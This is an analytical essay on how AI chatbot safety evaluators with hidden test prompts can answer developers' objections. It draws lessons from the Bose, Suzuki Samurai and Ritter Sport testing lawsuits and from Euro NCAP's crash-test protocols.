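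Premise 3 is mostly right, with exceptions. One sample was enough to reveal the odd instruction in all of ADL's questions. Results listed by code number can also identify a possibly faulty item without revealing its text. If six products that handle nearly every other message well all fail item 83, either they share a weakness or the item is faulty. The developer can then ask for that one item to be examined.

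Premise 4 contains the best part of the argument. A developer has a stronger motive than anyone else to find mistakes, and it sometimes knows things that a reviewer doesn't. When Google objected in 2025 that some items in the Gemini assessment were not available to users under 18, it relied on knowledge of its own product. But a developer can share that knowledge without reading the items. For instance, it can give an independent reviewer a list of features that minors cannot use, and the reviewer can compare the list with the items in confidence.

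Experience with full disclosure is limited, but ADL's first study does not suggest that it produces better objections. Meta and Google could have examined each of the 86 statements, but their reported replies were about versions, products and the multiple-choice format. These brief statements to reporters may not reflect everything the companies found. ADL researcher Morgan Clark told Adler that most of the developers ADL contacted about its later index were very interested in the prompts. They may have wanted to check the prompts, train on them, or both.

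The argument therefore has force only when the finding's margin is narrow. In that case, the evaluator can let an independent reviewer examine every item, or it can make a weaker claim, such as "Between 87% and 99%, so we cannot tell whether it meets our threshold", which is much harder to dispute than "fail".

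## What courts have asked of consumer product testers

Manufacturers accused product testers of unfair methods long before Google did, and some sued. Judges in those lawsuits could make both sides disclose test logs, videotapes and private remarks, and had to decide which faults in a test mattered. Two well-documented cases involve Consumers Union, the American nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, and a third involves Stiftung Warentest, a German foundation that tests consumer goods.

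### A loudspeaker with wandering instruments

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed 24 loudspeakers and also discussed the Bose 901, an unconventional system that bounces eight-ninths of its sound off the walls. The review gave the Bose some praise but complained that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Consumers Union refused to retract this, and Bose sued for product disparagement, which means publishing a false and damaging claim about a product.

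In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers U. of US, Inc* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts reconstructed how the testers had worked. Five employees compared the speakers with a hidden reference speaker. But the remark about wandering instruments came from a separate session, in which two engineers, Arnold Seligson and Alan Lefkow, played records for several hours and noted what they heard. The magazine called the two men a panel, a term Seligson conceded was "possibly a mite misleading". He had also adjusted the conventional speakers' laboratory scores to fit his own impressions. He had no laboratory score for the Bose 901 because Consumers Union did not know how to calculate one.

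The judge agreed with Bose that readers would wrongly think the ratings were objective, but ruled against Bose on this point because a misleading description of the method does not in itself disparage the product, and a rating for sound quality is an opinion that nobody can prove true or false. Bose also disputed a statement that its speaker needed a "rather gigantic amount of power". Either side could have measured the power under the original test conditions, but neither did, and Bose lost because the maker in a disparagement case has to prove the statement false.

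The remaining issue was the phrase "about the room". Seligson testified that he had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers, which happens to some extent with any stereo system. He insisted that "about" could describe that movement. The judge did not believe him and concluded that Consumers Union had published a false statement knowingly or recklessly.

This standard, called "actual malice", comes from the 1964 libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan*. A public official, or a company that counts as a public figure, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require ill will, and neither ill will nor a careless mistake is enough to prove it.

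An appeals court overturned the ruling, and in 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three. Justice Stevens accepted that the sentence was inaccurate and that Seligson's defence of it was not credible. But Stevens reasoned that Seligson had chosen the wrong words while trying to describe a strange effect, and that stubbornly defending them at trial did not prove he knew they were wrong when he wrote them.

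The Court did not decide whether actual malice governs product disparagement. "We express no view on that ruling," Stevens wrote, before applying the standard for the purposes of the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that Bose had not contested the standard on appeal. In 1985 the New Jersey Superior Court nonetheless read the decision as implicitly extending the standard to such cases, while acknowledging that the Court had disclaimed doing so. Because the Court left the question open, a developer that sued an AI evaluator could still argue for a standard that is easier to meet.

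### The recordings that Bose never got

The part of the case most relevant to an evaluator with secret prompts is a ruling on damages that the Supreme Court never discussed. Consumers Union refused to tell Bose which recordings the two engineers had played. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc* (1981), a second judge of the Massachusetts court found that Bose therefore could not refute the claim by playing the same recordings to customers. Even if a speaker sounded fine in a shop, buyers could worry about how other records would sound at home.

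The judge used this finding to link the sentence to lost sales, which he estimated at 824 units at $129 each, or $106,296. He added $9,000 for the time Dr Amar Bose, the company's founder, had spent trying to repair the damage. Bose lost this $115,296 award on appeal, so the ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is sensible. If a published claim is false, a tester that withholds its test material makes the harm harder to undo, and a court may make it pay for that.

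At the oral argument in *Bose Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (1983), Bose's lawyer said that Dr Bose met the testers in June 1970 and asked them to demonstrate the effect on speakers they had there. According to the lawyer, they refused, although it would have taken only half an hour to set up, and Seligson then promised to supply the recordings but never did.

Consumers Union had less reason for secrecy than an AI evaluator does. Bose could hardly have redesigned its loudspeaker to suit a few records, and it couldn't have changed the speakers it had already sold, whereas Google can change its answer to a prompt for every user at once. Still, an evaluator could offer the demonstration that Dr Bose wanted by inviting the developer to watch someone type in a few failed prompts that the evaluator is ready to retire. Because the answers vary, the evaluator and developer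 should agree beforehand on how many times to try each prompt.

The case also included a dispute over a conflict of interest. Seligson held a patent on a loudspeaker, and Bose had hired a private detective to investigate it by posing as a potential licensee. The trial judge found that Bose had not proved that the patent biased him. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators with funders in the industry, but Consumers Union would have had an easier time in court if someone without a patent had done the listening.

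### The Samurai and the altered course

The Suzuki Samurai was a small off-road vehicle with a reputation for tipping over. In 1988, while preparing one for testing, a Consumers Union employee rolled it onto its side at 15 miles per hour on a snowy gravel road. The formal tests led to another lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the tests in detail in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003).

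To test how a car handles in an emergency, Consumers Union had its drivers swerve around an obstacle into the next lane and then immediately back. On the standard course, which it had used since 1973, they began the turn 60 feet before the obstacle and had 60 feet beyond it to return to their lane. On April 20, 1988, two test drivers took the Samurai through this course 37 times, reaching more than 50 mph, without tipping it. One wrote that it "never felt like it would tip over". The other rated it above the three other vehicles he drove that day.

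A former employee said that Irwin Landau, the editor who was to write the article, then told one of the drivers, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the technical director, drove next, although he was not a test driver. On his tenth run two wheels left the ground, and an onlooker shouted "yeah!" Pittle said he had not tipped the car on purpose.

The head of car testing then redesigned the course to reproduce Pittle's swerve. Drivers now had to begin the turn 50 feet before the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet farther to the left. The Samurai tipped four times at around 40 mph. Outriggers, which work like training wheels, stopped it from rolling over.

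| Date | Course | Driver | Result for the Samurai |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Standard | Sheehan | No tip in 16 runs |
| April 20 | Standard | Small | No tip in 21 runs |
| April 20 | Standard | Pittle | Tipped on 10th run |
| April 26 | Altered | Wood | Tipped on 15th run |
| April 26 | Altered | Small | Tipped on 2nd run |
| May 12 | Altered | Small | Tipped on 5th run |
| May 12 | Altered | Wood | Tipped on 2nd run |

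Two Jeeps, an Isuzu Trooper and a Ford Festiva went through the altered course without tipping. A videotape of the Samurai's April 26 runs recorded staff saying "That looked pretty good" and "All right Ricky baby" after the Samurai tipped. Consumers Union says it added the May session to test a version with a new suspension, while Suzuki suspects the testers mainly wanted footage for a press conference.

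*Consumer Reports* rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" that July. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) refused to open a defect investigation and criticised such tests because they "do not provide for repeatable, reproducible results". The agency thought that almost any light utility vehicle would roll over with the right driver. Britain's transport department also found that the driver strongly influenced the results.

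### Why the appeals court allowed a trial

Suzuki did not sue until April 1996, after Consumers Union had referred again to the rating at least 24 times, including in its 60th anniversary issue that January. A district judge dismissed the case without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. When judges decide whether a case needs a trial, they must read the evidence in the way that most favours the side asking for one. The Ninth Circuit therefore found only that a reasonable jury could conclude that Consumers Union had rigged its test.

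Judge Tashima, who wrote the main opinion, gave two reasons. The first was the sequence of events: the Samurai passed, someone reportedly promised to roll it, and the testers changed the course, kept driving until it tipped, and then seemed pleased. The second was a possible financial motive, since Consumers Union had committed about $30 million to a new headquarters and later used the Samurai story to raise money. Tashima accepted that motive alone cannot prove actual malice but held that a jury could consider it with the other evidence.

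His other reason was that Consumers Union had never answered the criticism that its results depended on the driver, though it had answered NHTSA on other points. The agency had compared the Samurai's six fatal rollovers per 100,000 vehicles with the Ford Bronco II's 19. Consumers Union replied that 64% of single-vehicle Samurai accidents in 1986 involved a rollover, against 8% for full-sized sedans. Suzuki disputed this reply too, but Tashima considered it reasonable. A tester could disagree with its critics as long as it did not avoid evidence that might prove it wrong.

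The three judges on the panel all disagreed. Judge Ferguson would have dismissed the case. Judge Graber thought that only two statements, both from 1996, could go to a jury. In a photo caption, Consumers Union wrote that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", but a jury might find that the testers had to coax it into rolling over. In the other statement, Consumers Union wrote that it had altered the course "because" it had discovered a tendency to roll over, but a jury might find that it had altered the course to produce one. These were the only two statements that Judges Tashima and Graber agreed could go to a jury. Both are short later summaries that lack the detail of the original article.

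### Kozinski's defence of disclosed methods

The full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Kozinski dissented, joined by ten colleagues. He pointed out that the magazine had told readers in its 1988 article that the Samurai did well on the standard course, that a staff member then nearly tipped it, and how far the testers moved the cones. Courts protect an opinion when the publisher states the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge whether those facts support it. Kozinski added that this rule would protect even a rating based on a Ouija board, if the magazine disclosed it.

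He also defended the alteration itself, comparing it to a test of a clothes dryer that sometimes causes fires. If a standard load of laundry doesn't catch fire in the dryer, a tester might try more flammable fabrics that people have begun to use. If those burn in this dryer and not in others, the tester has found a danger, and nobody would call the test a fraud because the first load didn't burn. Consumers Union had designed its standard course before tall vehicles became popular, and none of the 500 or so vehicles it had tested on that course had rolled over.

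Kozinski is right about the alteration. Buyers can't learn much about rollovers from a test that nearly every vehicle passes, and a near-accident is a good reason to look more closely. He also noted that in 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to develop a driving test for rollovers, and that the agency considered Consumers Union's test, among others. The agency eventually chose tests with fewer turns, which reduced but did not eliminate the driver's influence.

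The comparison with other vehicles is weaker than he suggests. If we count the runs up to each tip, the Samurai tipped four times in 24 runs on the altered course, or about once in six. The Trooper made only four runs, and hit cones in three of them. A vehicle exactly as likely to tip as the Samurai would get through four runs without tipping almost half the time, since (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48. It would take 17 runs without tipping to bring that probability below 5%. This calculation assumes that all the runs were equally demanding, which they probably weren't, but it shows why a tester should report the number of runs for every product.

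The passages Kozinski quotes from the article give distances and speeds but not the number of runs. When NHTSA considered the test, it raised the related problem that a course adjusted to one vehicle may not be the hardest for another. The testers had built the altered course around the Samurai's near-accident and did not build another around the Trooper's weaknesses. Their results are therefore good evidence that the Samurai could tip in a sudden swerve, but weaker evidence of how it compared with its rivals.

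### What the lawsuits cost

Isuzu also sued Consumers Union over later tests in which a Trooper tipped. A California district court refused to dismiss that case in 1999, relying heavily on NHTSA's criticism of the test Consumers Union had used on the Samurai. In 2000 a jury found some of the statements about the Trooper false but awarded Isuzu no damages. Kozinski cites a newspaper report that Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million on the Suzuki and Isuzu cases, and the two carmakers more than $25 million, by September 1999.

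Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004, after eight years of litigation, without any payment. Consumers Union stood by its rating but said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. That statement clarified the word "easily", which Consumers Union had used in a 1996 caption and could have left out.

Ferguson and Kozinski both warned that costs on this scale would silence smaller organisations even when they were right. That concern applies strongly to AI evaluators, most of which have far less money than the companies they test. Actual malice is a hard standard for a developer to meet, but an evaluator may run out of money before a court applies it.

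### The German standard and the Ritter Sport case

German law puts more weight on how a tester works. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a dispute over Stiftung Warentest's tests of ski bindings. It held that a published comparison is lawful if the testing was neutral, expert and objective. The court considered testing objective if the testers made a genuine effort to get the right result, even if the result was wrong. Testers have wide discretion in choosing methods and drawing conclusions, as long as their choices are defensible. This discretion applies to evaluations, but any separate statement of fact must still be true.

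Stiftung Warentest also gives makers a chance to object before it publishes. It sends each maker the measurements for its own product, without the ratings, and considers any reply. An AI evaluator could send a developer its counts by category, with the dates and account settings, while keeping the prompts private. It should finish testing and save its records before it contacts the developer because, unlike a chocolate maker whose bars have already been tested, a developer can change its system's answers. Google did so after seeing the institute's draft.

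In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest published a test of 26 nut chocolates that rated Ritter Sport's whole hazelnut bar "deficient" because its label listed a "natural flavouring". Roth (2015) recounts in *Quadratisch, praktisch, natürlich?* that the testers had detected piperonal, a flavouring, in the chocolate and concluded that it could not be natural. Ritter Sport obtained an injunction on November 28, with support from its supplier, Symrise. The injunction barred Stiftung Warentest from claiming that the piperonal was chemically produced and so not a natural flavouring, according to Symrise's law firm, Clifford Chance (2014).

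A Munich court upheld the injunction in January 2014. ConfectioneryNews' *Ritter Sport wins 'natural flavor' German court battle* (2014) reports that the judges considered the flavouring natural under EU rules. The dispute was evidently in part about what "natural" means, since the law journal GRUR-Prax (2014) titled its note on the ruling "Chemically altered flavourings can be 'natural'" (in German).

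Stiftung Warentest appealed and lost again that September. The most detailed description of the outcome comes from Ritter Sport's own lawyers, Gleiss Lutz, who present it as a complete victory. Their *Ritter SPORT successfully defends appeal brought by Stiftung Warentest* describes a ban on claiming "to have proven" that the company used a synthetic flavouring. That wording reflects the tester's mistake, which was to present an inference as an established fact. Stiftung Warentest had measured piperonal but only inferred how it was made. Gleiss Lutz writes that the January ruling acknowledged the tester's broad discretion but found that the facts did not justify its statements.

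The ruling did not establish where the piperonal came from. German courts grant such injunctions if a party makes its case credible, for instance with sworn statements, and leave full proof for a later trial. Symrise blurred the difference by saying in one statement both that the two companies had "proven" the flavouring natural and that they had "credibly demonstrated" it. A Stiftung Warentest spokesperson told Just Food that the appeal concerned only whether the organisation could publish its claims, and that no court had yet asked Ritter to prove that the flavouring was natural. Symrise had said in court that the piperonal came from the sassafras tree, but it bought the ingredient from a supplier it did not name.

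Here the product's supplier had the secret and the tester had to guess, much as AI evaluators have to guess what goes on inside a chatbot. Stiftung Warentest could have written that it had found piperonal and doubted that anyone could make it naturally. That would probably have been safer, and would have pressed Ritter Sport to name the source. By claiming more, Stiftung Warentest shifted attention from the company's evidence to the foundation's own.

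German courts don't object to a rating just because it is harsh. In 2011 a court in Düsseldorf allowed a testing foundation to rate a yoghurt "deficient" for a misleading reference to natural strawberry flavour, according to a summary by the lawyer Ole Damm. Anyone could read the misleading words on the label.

### How far a hidden test would earn the same protection

Applying these cases to AI evaluators requires inference, and this section is not legal advice. Laws differ between countries and between American states, and a judge may find that a chatbot has little in common with a loudspeaker.

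In the United States, the protection of the actual malice standard depends on what the evaluator believed, so it covers tests with hidden items as well as published ones. Keeping prompts secret for a good reason does not suggest that the evaluator doubts its results. The protection Kozinski described, for opinions based on disclosed facts, is harder to qualify for, and how much of it a published specification provides depends on the statement at issue.

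| Example of a statement | Kind of statement | What readers need in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Overview is an unacceptable risk for children" | Opinion | The percentages, the threshold and the rules for ratings |
| "It responded suitably to 58% of 214 crisis disclosures" | Fact | The prompts, the answers and the marks |
| "It has no way of detecting a crisis" | Inference about the cause | Evidence from inside the product |

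The first statement can get most of the protection even if the prompts stay private. If the evaluator publishes its specification, counts and rating rules, readers can decide whether 58% deserves the label. They could disagree with it, just as readers of *Consumer Reports* could disagree with the magazine because they never swerve at 40 mph.

Publishing the specification helps much less with the second statement. A reader of the Samurai article could lay out the same course with traffic cones in an empty car park, but a reader of a specification can only build a similar test. The specification is also a factual claim about the hidden items. If it describes 214 messages as disclosing a crisis but 40 of them are ordinary complaints about school, the evaluator has misdescribed the basis of its opinion, and the opinion loses its protection. Before publishing, the evaluator should have clinicians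 confirm that the items match their description and keep a record of their decisions.

The third statement repeats Stiftung Warentest's mistake. An evaluator can see a product's answers but not what caused them. AI Overview responded suitably to many of the institute's crisis messages, so it clearly detects some of them. Even a product that failed every time might have detected the crisis and then failed to show the hotline. It is safer to report the answers and label any explanation as a guess. The same applies when a developer's score rises and the evaluator suspects it of training on leaked prompts.

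Even complete disclosure might not prevent a trial. Kozinski's argument did not prevail, and the Ninth Circuit let the Samurai case continue even though Consumers Union had published the distances on both courses. A specification should therefore improve the legal position of an evaluator with hidden items, but it can't be expected to rule out a lawsuit.

### Changing an AI test after the first results

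AI evaluators routinely change their tests. When a model answers well, they try a different wording, and when it fails, they look for similar failures. This is how they find faults, but to a jury it could look like Consumers Union's staff driving the Suzuki Samurai again and again until it tipped.

Suppose a chatbot handles 196 of 200 crisis messages well. The evaluator studies the four failures and writes 50 new messages like them, and the chatbot handles 30 of those well. The evaluator should report both results, 98% and 60%, and explain that it wrote the second set to explore a weakness. Reporting only the 60% would mislead parents about how the chatbot handles crisis messages in general. Combining the two sets gives 90%, but that figure depends mostly on how many difficult messages the evaluator added.

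To compare the first chatbot with a second, the evaluator would have to send the second all 250 messages. The last 50 would still be unfair to the first chatbot, because the evaluator wrote them around its failures. The evaluator could correct this by writing another 50 around the second chatbot's failures and sending those to both. Similarly, Consumers Union would have needed a second course designed around the Trooper to show fairly that it was more stable than the Samurai.

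Before it starts testing, the evaluator should also decide how many attempts to make, and it should report every attempt. The judges in the Suzuki case could not tell whether Pittle had planned to make ten runs or stopped because the car had tipped. They would have known from a single line in a test plan giving the number of runs. A verifiable date on the plan would also let the evaluator prove that it had not added the line later.

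Staff remarks are harder to regulate. People who look for faults are pleased when they find one, and Kozinski rightly observed that this pleasure doesn't show that anyone lied. Testers shouldn't have to hide it, but an evaluator can keep it from affecting the score, for example by giving the answers to graders who don't know which product produced them.

### Answering critics and repeating old ratings

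The Ninth Circuit's other complaint, that Consumers Union had answered NHTSA's points about accident statistics but not the one about drivers, is easier to avoid. Consumers Union could have had several drivers take each vehicle through the course and published how their results differed. Suzuki suggested fitting instruments to record how each driver steered. For a chatbot test, the equivalents are transcripts, repeated runs and a second scorer.

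Google made several specific complaints about the institute's July report, including that some queries were ambiguous and that users normally ask follow-up questions. The institute would be in a stronger position if it answered each one in writing. For example, it could report the results with the ambiguous queries excluded, which would not reveal any of the queries. The answers do not have to persuade Google, since Consumers Union's reply on accident statistics never persuaded Suzuki.

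An evaluator also needs to be careful when it repeats a rating. Suzuki sued after an anniversary issue, published eight years after the test, reduced a 6,500-word article to a caption. AI products change much faster than cars, and most people will see the institute's label in a headline without the details. A label such as "Unacceptable risk, tested May to July 2026" at least includes the date. If the developer produces good evidence that it has fixed the product, the evaluator should add that evidence to the rating or test again before repeating the rating. Otherwise it would be repeating a claim it has reason to doubt, which could count as recklessness.

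### What a court could order an evaluator to show

A plaintiff in a US product disparagement case usually has to prove that the statement was false. To disprove the 58%, a developer would need the 214 messages, the answers and the marks, so a judge would probably order the evaluator to produce them. The developer could also ask for discarded runs, earlier drafts of the test and internal messages, the kind of evidence that hurt Consumers Union.

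The judge could keep all of this private. American federal courts can issue protective orders that limit who may see confidential research and what they may do with it. In commercial cases, these orders often restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and independent experts who have promised not to share them with the company. A judge could apply the same rule to test prompts, so that an expert working for Google could check all 214 while Google's engineers saw none. The court could also appoint its own expert.

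German courts can restrict access to business secrets too, but at least one person from each party must normally be able to see them. A developer could choose an in-house lawyer instead of an engineer, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to keep that person away from its product teams. German injunctions can also come quickly. Ritter Sport got one within days of the test report, so an evaluator should have its evidence ready before publishing in Germany. In the Bose case, by contrast, the American judge who awarded damages refused to order a retraction or ban the statement, partly because Consumers Union had not repeated it in more than ten years.

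Secrecy is hardest to maintain at a trial, because American courts presume that the public may see the evidence on which they rely. But hardly any AI test item will stay useful for as long as a lawsuit can last. Thirteen years passed between Bose's lawsuit and the Supreme Court's decision, and eight between Suzuki's lawsuit and the settlement. An evaluator whose prompts became public at trial would usually lose only old ones, and its legal bills would be a much greater danger.

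A developer that sued would have to disclose its records as well. If Google told a court that it had failed to replicate many of the responses, the institute's lawyers could ask for its prompts, accounts, dates and results, and for the changes it made after reading the draft. Documents from earlier lawsuits by injured people suggested that Suzuki knew the Samurai was prone to roll over, and Consumers Union cited them in its own defence. A company that has found the same faults in its private tests has a good reason to complain to reporters instead of suing.

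## How car crash-test programmes govern their protocols

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) crashes new cars under harsher conditions than the law requires and publishes ratings for buyers. Carmakers have a say in these tests, unlike Bose and Suzuki, which had none in how Consumers Union tested their products. Euro NCAP discusses its test protocols with makers and publishes them before they take effect. In one test it chooses at random which parts of the car to hit, so makers know the rules but not the exact points of impact. The Youth AI Safety Institute compares its own work to crash testing. The comparison is useful for working out how to make and apply rules, but less useful for judging what a high score proves.

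### Who writes the rules

Euro NCAP's members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer organisations, but no carmakers. Its board elects the president. In October 2024, Euro NCAP announced the election of Céline Vallaude, who represents a French ministry and works for UTAC, a vehicle-testing company (Euro NCAP, 2024). Working groups draft the protocols. A former president led the group on post-crash rescue, which worked with experts from the firefighters' association CTIF (CTIF, *Euro NCAP’s 2026 protocol*).

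In its roadmap *Vision 2030*, Euro NCAP describes consulting manufacturers, suppliers and research groups. It admits that while negotiating the 2023 rules it postponed several items and sometimes softened requirements to make new technology easier to introduce. It still expected some makers to find the rules impossible to meet. Makers therefore influence how hard the tests are, and buyers have to trust Euro NCAP not to concede too much. An AI evaluator that consulted developers could ease that worry by publishing each request for a change and its answer.

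Every protocol has a version number and an effective date. Euro NCAP (2024) issued version 0.9 of its 2026 frontal-collision rules in December 2024, which gave carmakers about a year to prepare, and noted that minor changes might follow. Major revisions will now come every three years, according to Euro NCAP (2025), and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives the next dates as 2029 and 2032. Smaller changes come in between. For example, the pedestrian protocol reached version 1.2 in July 2026, six months after the new rules took effect.

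A year's notice suits carmakers, who need years to redesign a car body, but a chatbot may change dozens of times in a year. An AI evaluator could publish a new test specification perhaps two months before testing, leaving time to change the topics, thresholds and grading rules in response to objections. The test items would stay secret throughout.

### How Euro NCAP gets its cars

Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), members, car makers and third parties can all nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Each member sponsors at least one model a year, and each assessment uses up to four cars, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*.

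Letting makers pay for tests creates a conflict of interest, so the protocol limits their influence over the test. Euro NCAP normally tests the best-selling variant, whoever is paying, and the basic rating counts only standard safety equipment, with a few exceptions. Euro NCAP selects the cars at random, and they must match those on sale. Ideally they would come from a dealer or the production line, but Euro NCAP concedes that this often conflicts with makers' wish to have a rating ready at launch. The sponsor usually picks the laboratory, but no brand may use the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

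If inspectors find a prototype part in a car, Euro NCAP repeats the test and holds back the rating until it has the new result. For the maker's next two models, it also selects test cars by stricter methods, such as taking them from dealers' stock, at least a month after the first customers receive theirs. If the maker refuses to pay for the repeat, Euro NCAP can pay for it and report publicly that it found prototype parts.

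Before each test, the laboratory also compares the software version on the car's screen with the one the maker has declared the latest, and Euro NCAP publishes the version on its website. Chatbot developers could settle many disputes about which version an evaluator tested by showing a build number in the app.

### How a maker can question a result

Car makers' representatives can attend the preparations and check how the laboratory has set up the car. They may ask the staff to change something, but they may not themselves adjust anything that could influence the test, such as the position of a dummy. The laboratory warns representatives who do and sends them away if they keep interfering, and Euro NCAP may then ban them from future tests. ANCAP, the Australian counterpart, has a similar rule and also accepts written complaints when no ANCAP assessor is present.

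| Situation | What happens | Who pays for the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and maker disagree about the set-up | Euro NCAP's secretariat makes the final decision | No new test |
| The test broke the protocol | Euro NCAP repeats it, unless the error made no real difference to the rating | The laboratory, if it was at fault |
| The car did unexpectedly badly | The maker can get a retest if it finds the cause, corrects production and updates the cars already sold | The maker |
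| The maker has since improved the car | Euro NCAP can reassess it, but changes the published rating only if at least one of the four main scores rises by 10 percent | The maker |

The third row applies only if the original test took place no later than four months after the first deliveries. Euro NCAP then publishes the retest result and not the original. This is a reasonable exchange for cars because every owner gets the repair. AI evaluators also have to allow for patching, but they should publish the results from both before and after the fix, as Euro NCAP does after a reassessment.

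A maker can therefore contest a result with evidence, but the organisation that produced the result also judges the challenge. Euro NCAP has at least specified in advance what evidence it will accept and what the remedy will be, which few AI evaluators have done.

### The dispute of 1997

Relations were much worse at the start. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo received three stars out of four, four other models two, and the Rover 100 one. The testers had bought two new cars of each model.

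According to The Independent's *Nice car*, the British motor industry's trade association said the tests "have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them". Rover complained that the tests were too fast and more severe than the law required. Green (1997), a motoring columnist, gives the speeds as 40 mph for the new test and 35 mph for the upcoming legal test. A crash at 40 mph involves about 31% more energy, since (40/35)² ≈ 1.31. Adrian Hobbs, of the laboratory that ran the tests, replied that the laboratory had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die.

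Rover was right about the law, but every car on sale had to pass the legal test, so buyers would have learned nothing from a rating that only repeated it. Makers also argued that they tested their own cars much more extensively. A spokesman for the RAC, a British motoring club that helped to sponsor the tests, replied that the makers had never released results that would let buyers compare models.

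Some makers went further and claimed that no car could earn four stars. The Volvo S40 did so five months later, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). Euro NCAP's result sheet (1997) shows that it was the only one of 13 family cars in that round to do so. No maker can redesign a car in five months, so the S40 must already have been capable of four stars when those makers made their claim.

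But the S40 was a family saloon, so its result did not prove that a small car could do as well. Makers later argued that small cars could not earn five stars, but the Renault Modus did so in November 2004, according to an archived European Commission page. By then the early hostility had faded, and several makers were using their stars in advertisements.

An AI evaluator can answer a complaint that its standard is too strict in the same way, by pointing to a product that meets it. AI Mode's result on suicide, for instance, shows that the institute's threshold can be met on that subject. Google could reply that AI Overview lacks the context AI Mode has, so holding it to the same threshold is again like judging a small car by a large one, but that reply would be weak for explicit statements.

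### Declared results and random checks

The S40's sheet also lists where a dummy child's head had struck the front of the car. Three of the six points met the standard that legislators were then proposing. Six points say little about the rest of a bonnet, and if a maker knew them in advance it could soften the metal there and nowhere else. Today's method covers the whole front of the car without testing all of it. According to Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026), it works as follows:

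1. Before the laboratory marks or tests anything, the maker predicts the result at every point of a grid that covers the bonnet, the windscreen and the area around them.
2. The laboratory marks the grid on the car and compares three of its points with the maker's coordinates. They must agree to within 10 millimetres.
3. Euro NCAP's secretariat picks ten points at random, spread across the predicted colours in proportion. The maker can pay for up to ten more, but it has to ask when it hands in its predictions, and it cannot choose the points.
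4. The laboratory fires a dummy head at each chosen point at 40 km/h and measures the head injury criterion (HIC), a number calculated from how sharply the head slows down.
5. Euro NCAP divides the measured score for these points by the predicted score and multiplies the predicted total for the grid by the result.

Each point earns between zero and one, depending on its colour.

| Predicted colour | HIC | Score | Measured HIC that confirms the prediction |
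|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 650 | 1.00 | Under 722 |
| Yellow | 650 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 591 to 1,111 |
| Orange | 1,000 to 1,350 | 0.50 | 909 to 1,500 |
| Brown | 1,350 to 1,700 | 0.25 | 1,227 to 1,889 |
| Red | 1,700 or more | 0 | 1,545 or more |

Suppose a maker predicts a total of 20 points. The sampled points should score 8.0 by its prediction but score 7.2 when the laboratory tests them. The correction factor is 7.2 / 8.0 = 0.9, and the corrected total is 20 × 0.9 = 18. (A real sample scores in quarters of a point, so it would come to 7.0 or 7.25.)

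The correction factor can also raise a score. In the protocol's example, the maker predicts a total score of 154.25. Ten sampled test points score 7.00 together instead of the predicted 6.25, so the factor is 1.12 and the corrected total is 172.76. Three of the ten do better than the maker predicted. A fourth, which the maker predicted would be yellow, measures about 600. That would normally be green, but it is within the tolerance for yellow, so the protocol keeps the maker's prediction.

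Euro NCAP accepts factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and investigates any outside that range. In this example, each sampled point that came out one colour worse than predicted would lower the factor by 0.04. The factor would stay within the range if the maker's predictions were too optimistic by three colours in total, but a fourth would prompt an investigation.

Some points follow other rules. The roof and the pillars beside the windscreen count as red unless the maker has evidence that they protect a head. Makers may also mark up to eight small zones, such as those around the wipers, as unpredictable if they can justify it. The laboratory then tests one point in each zone, and the result counts directly. Green points in the open part of the windscreen are mostly exempt from the random selection, but the laboratory always tests at least one.

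Under this system, a maker gains nothing on average by exaggerating. If it overstates its whole grid by a tenth, the sampled points will tend to fall short in the same proportion, and the factor will cancel the exaggeration. But a maker that knows its car well can still gain something from the tolerance. A point with an HIC of 700 is yellow, but a maker that declares it green will keep the full score because any result under 722 confirms a green prediction. An evaluator that allows a similar margin should expect developers to claim the best result it permits.

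### Checking a developer's figures with hidden items

Euro NCAP's method could be adapted to AI evaluation, though no AI evaluator seems to use such an adaptation yet. The developer would divide its safety claims into categories by subject, language and type of user. It would declare the share of suitable answers in each category before knowing which categories the evaluator would check. The evaluator would then pick some categories at random and test them with hidden items.

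Suppose the developer declares figures for 40 categories, with an average of 90%. The evaluator picks ten categories, whose declared shares add up to 9.0, and sends 100 items in each. The measured shares add up to 8.1. The factor is again 0.9 (8.1 divided by 9.0), which corrects the overall average to 81%. The evaluator has sent 1,000 items instead of the 4,000 needed to test every category.

An average can hide a complete failure in one category, however. If all ten categories have a declared share of 90% and score 81%, the factor is 0.9, but it is also 0.9 if nine score exactly as declared and the product fails every item in the tenth. If the product fails completely in only one of the 40 categories, a random ten will miss that category three times out of four. Euro NCAP can tolerate a few misjudged spots on a bonnet, but a chatbot that mishandles every suicidal message in Spanish is dangerous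 however well it does elsewhere.

The evaluator should therefore always test the most serious subjects, in each language and for each type of user, and hold each to its own threshold. It can test a random sample of the rest. Developers could also mark categories as unpredictable, as carmakers can with the zones around the wipers, and the evaluator would test all of those.

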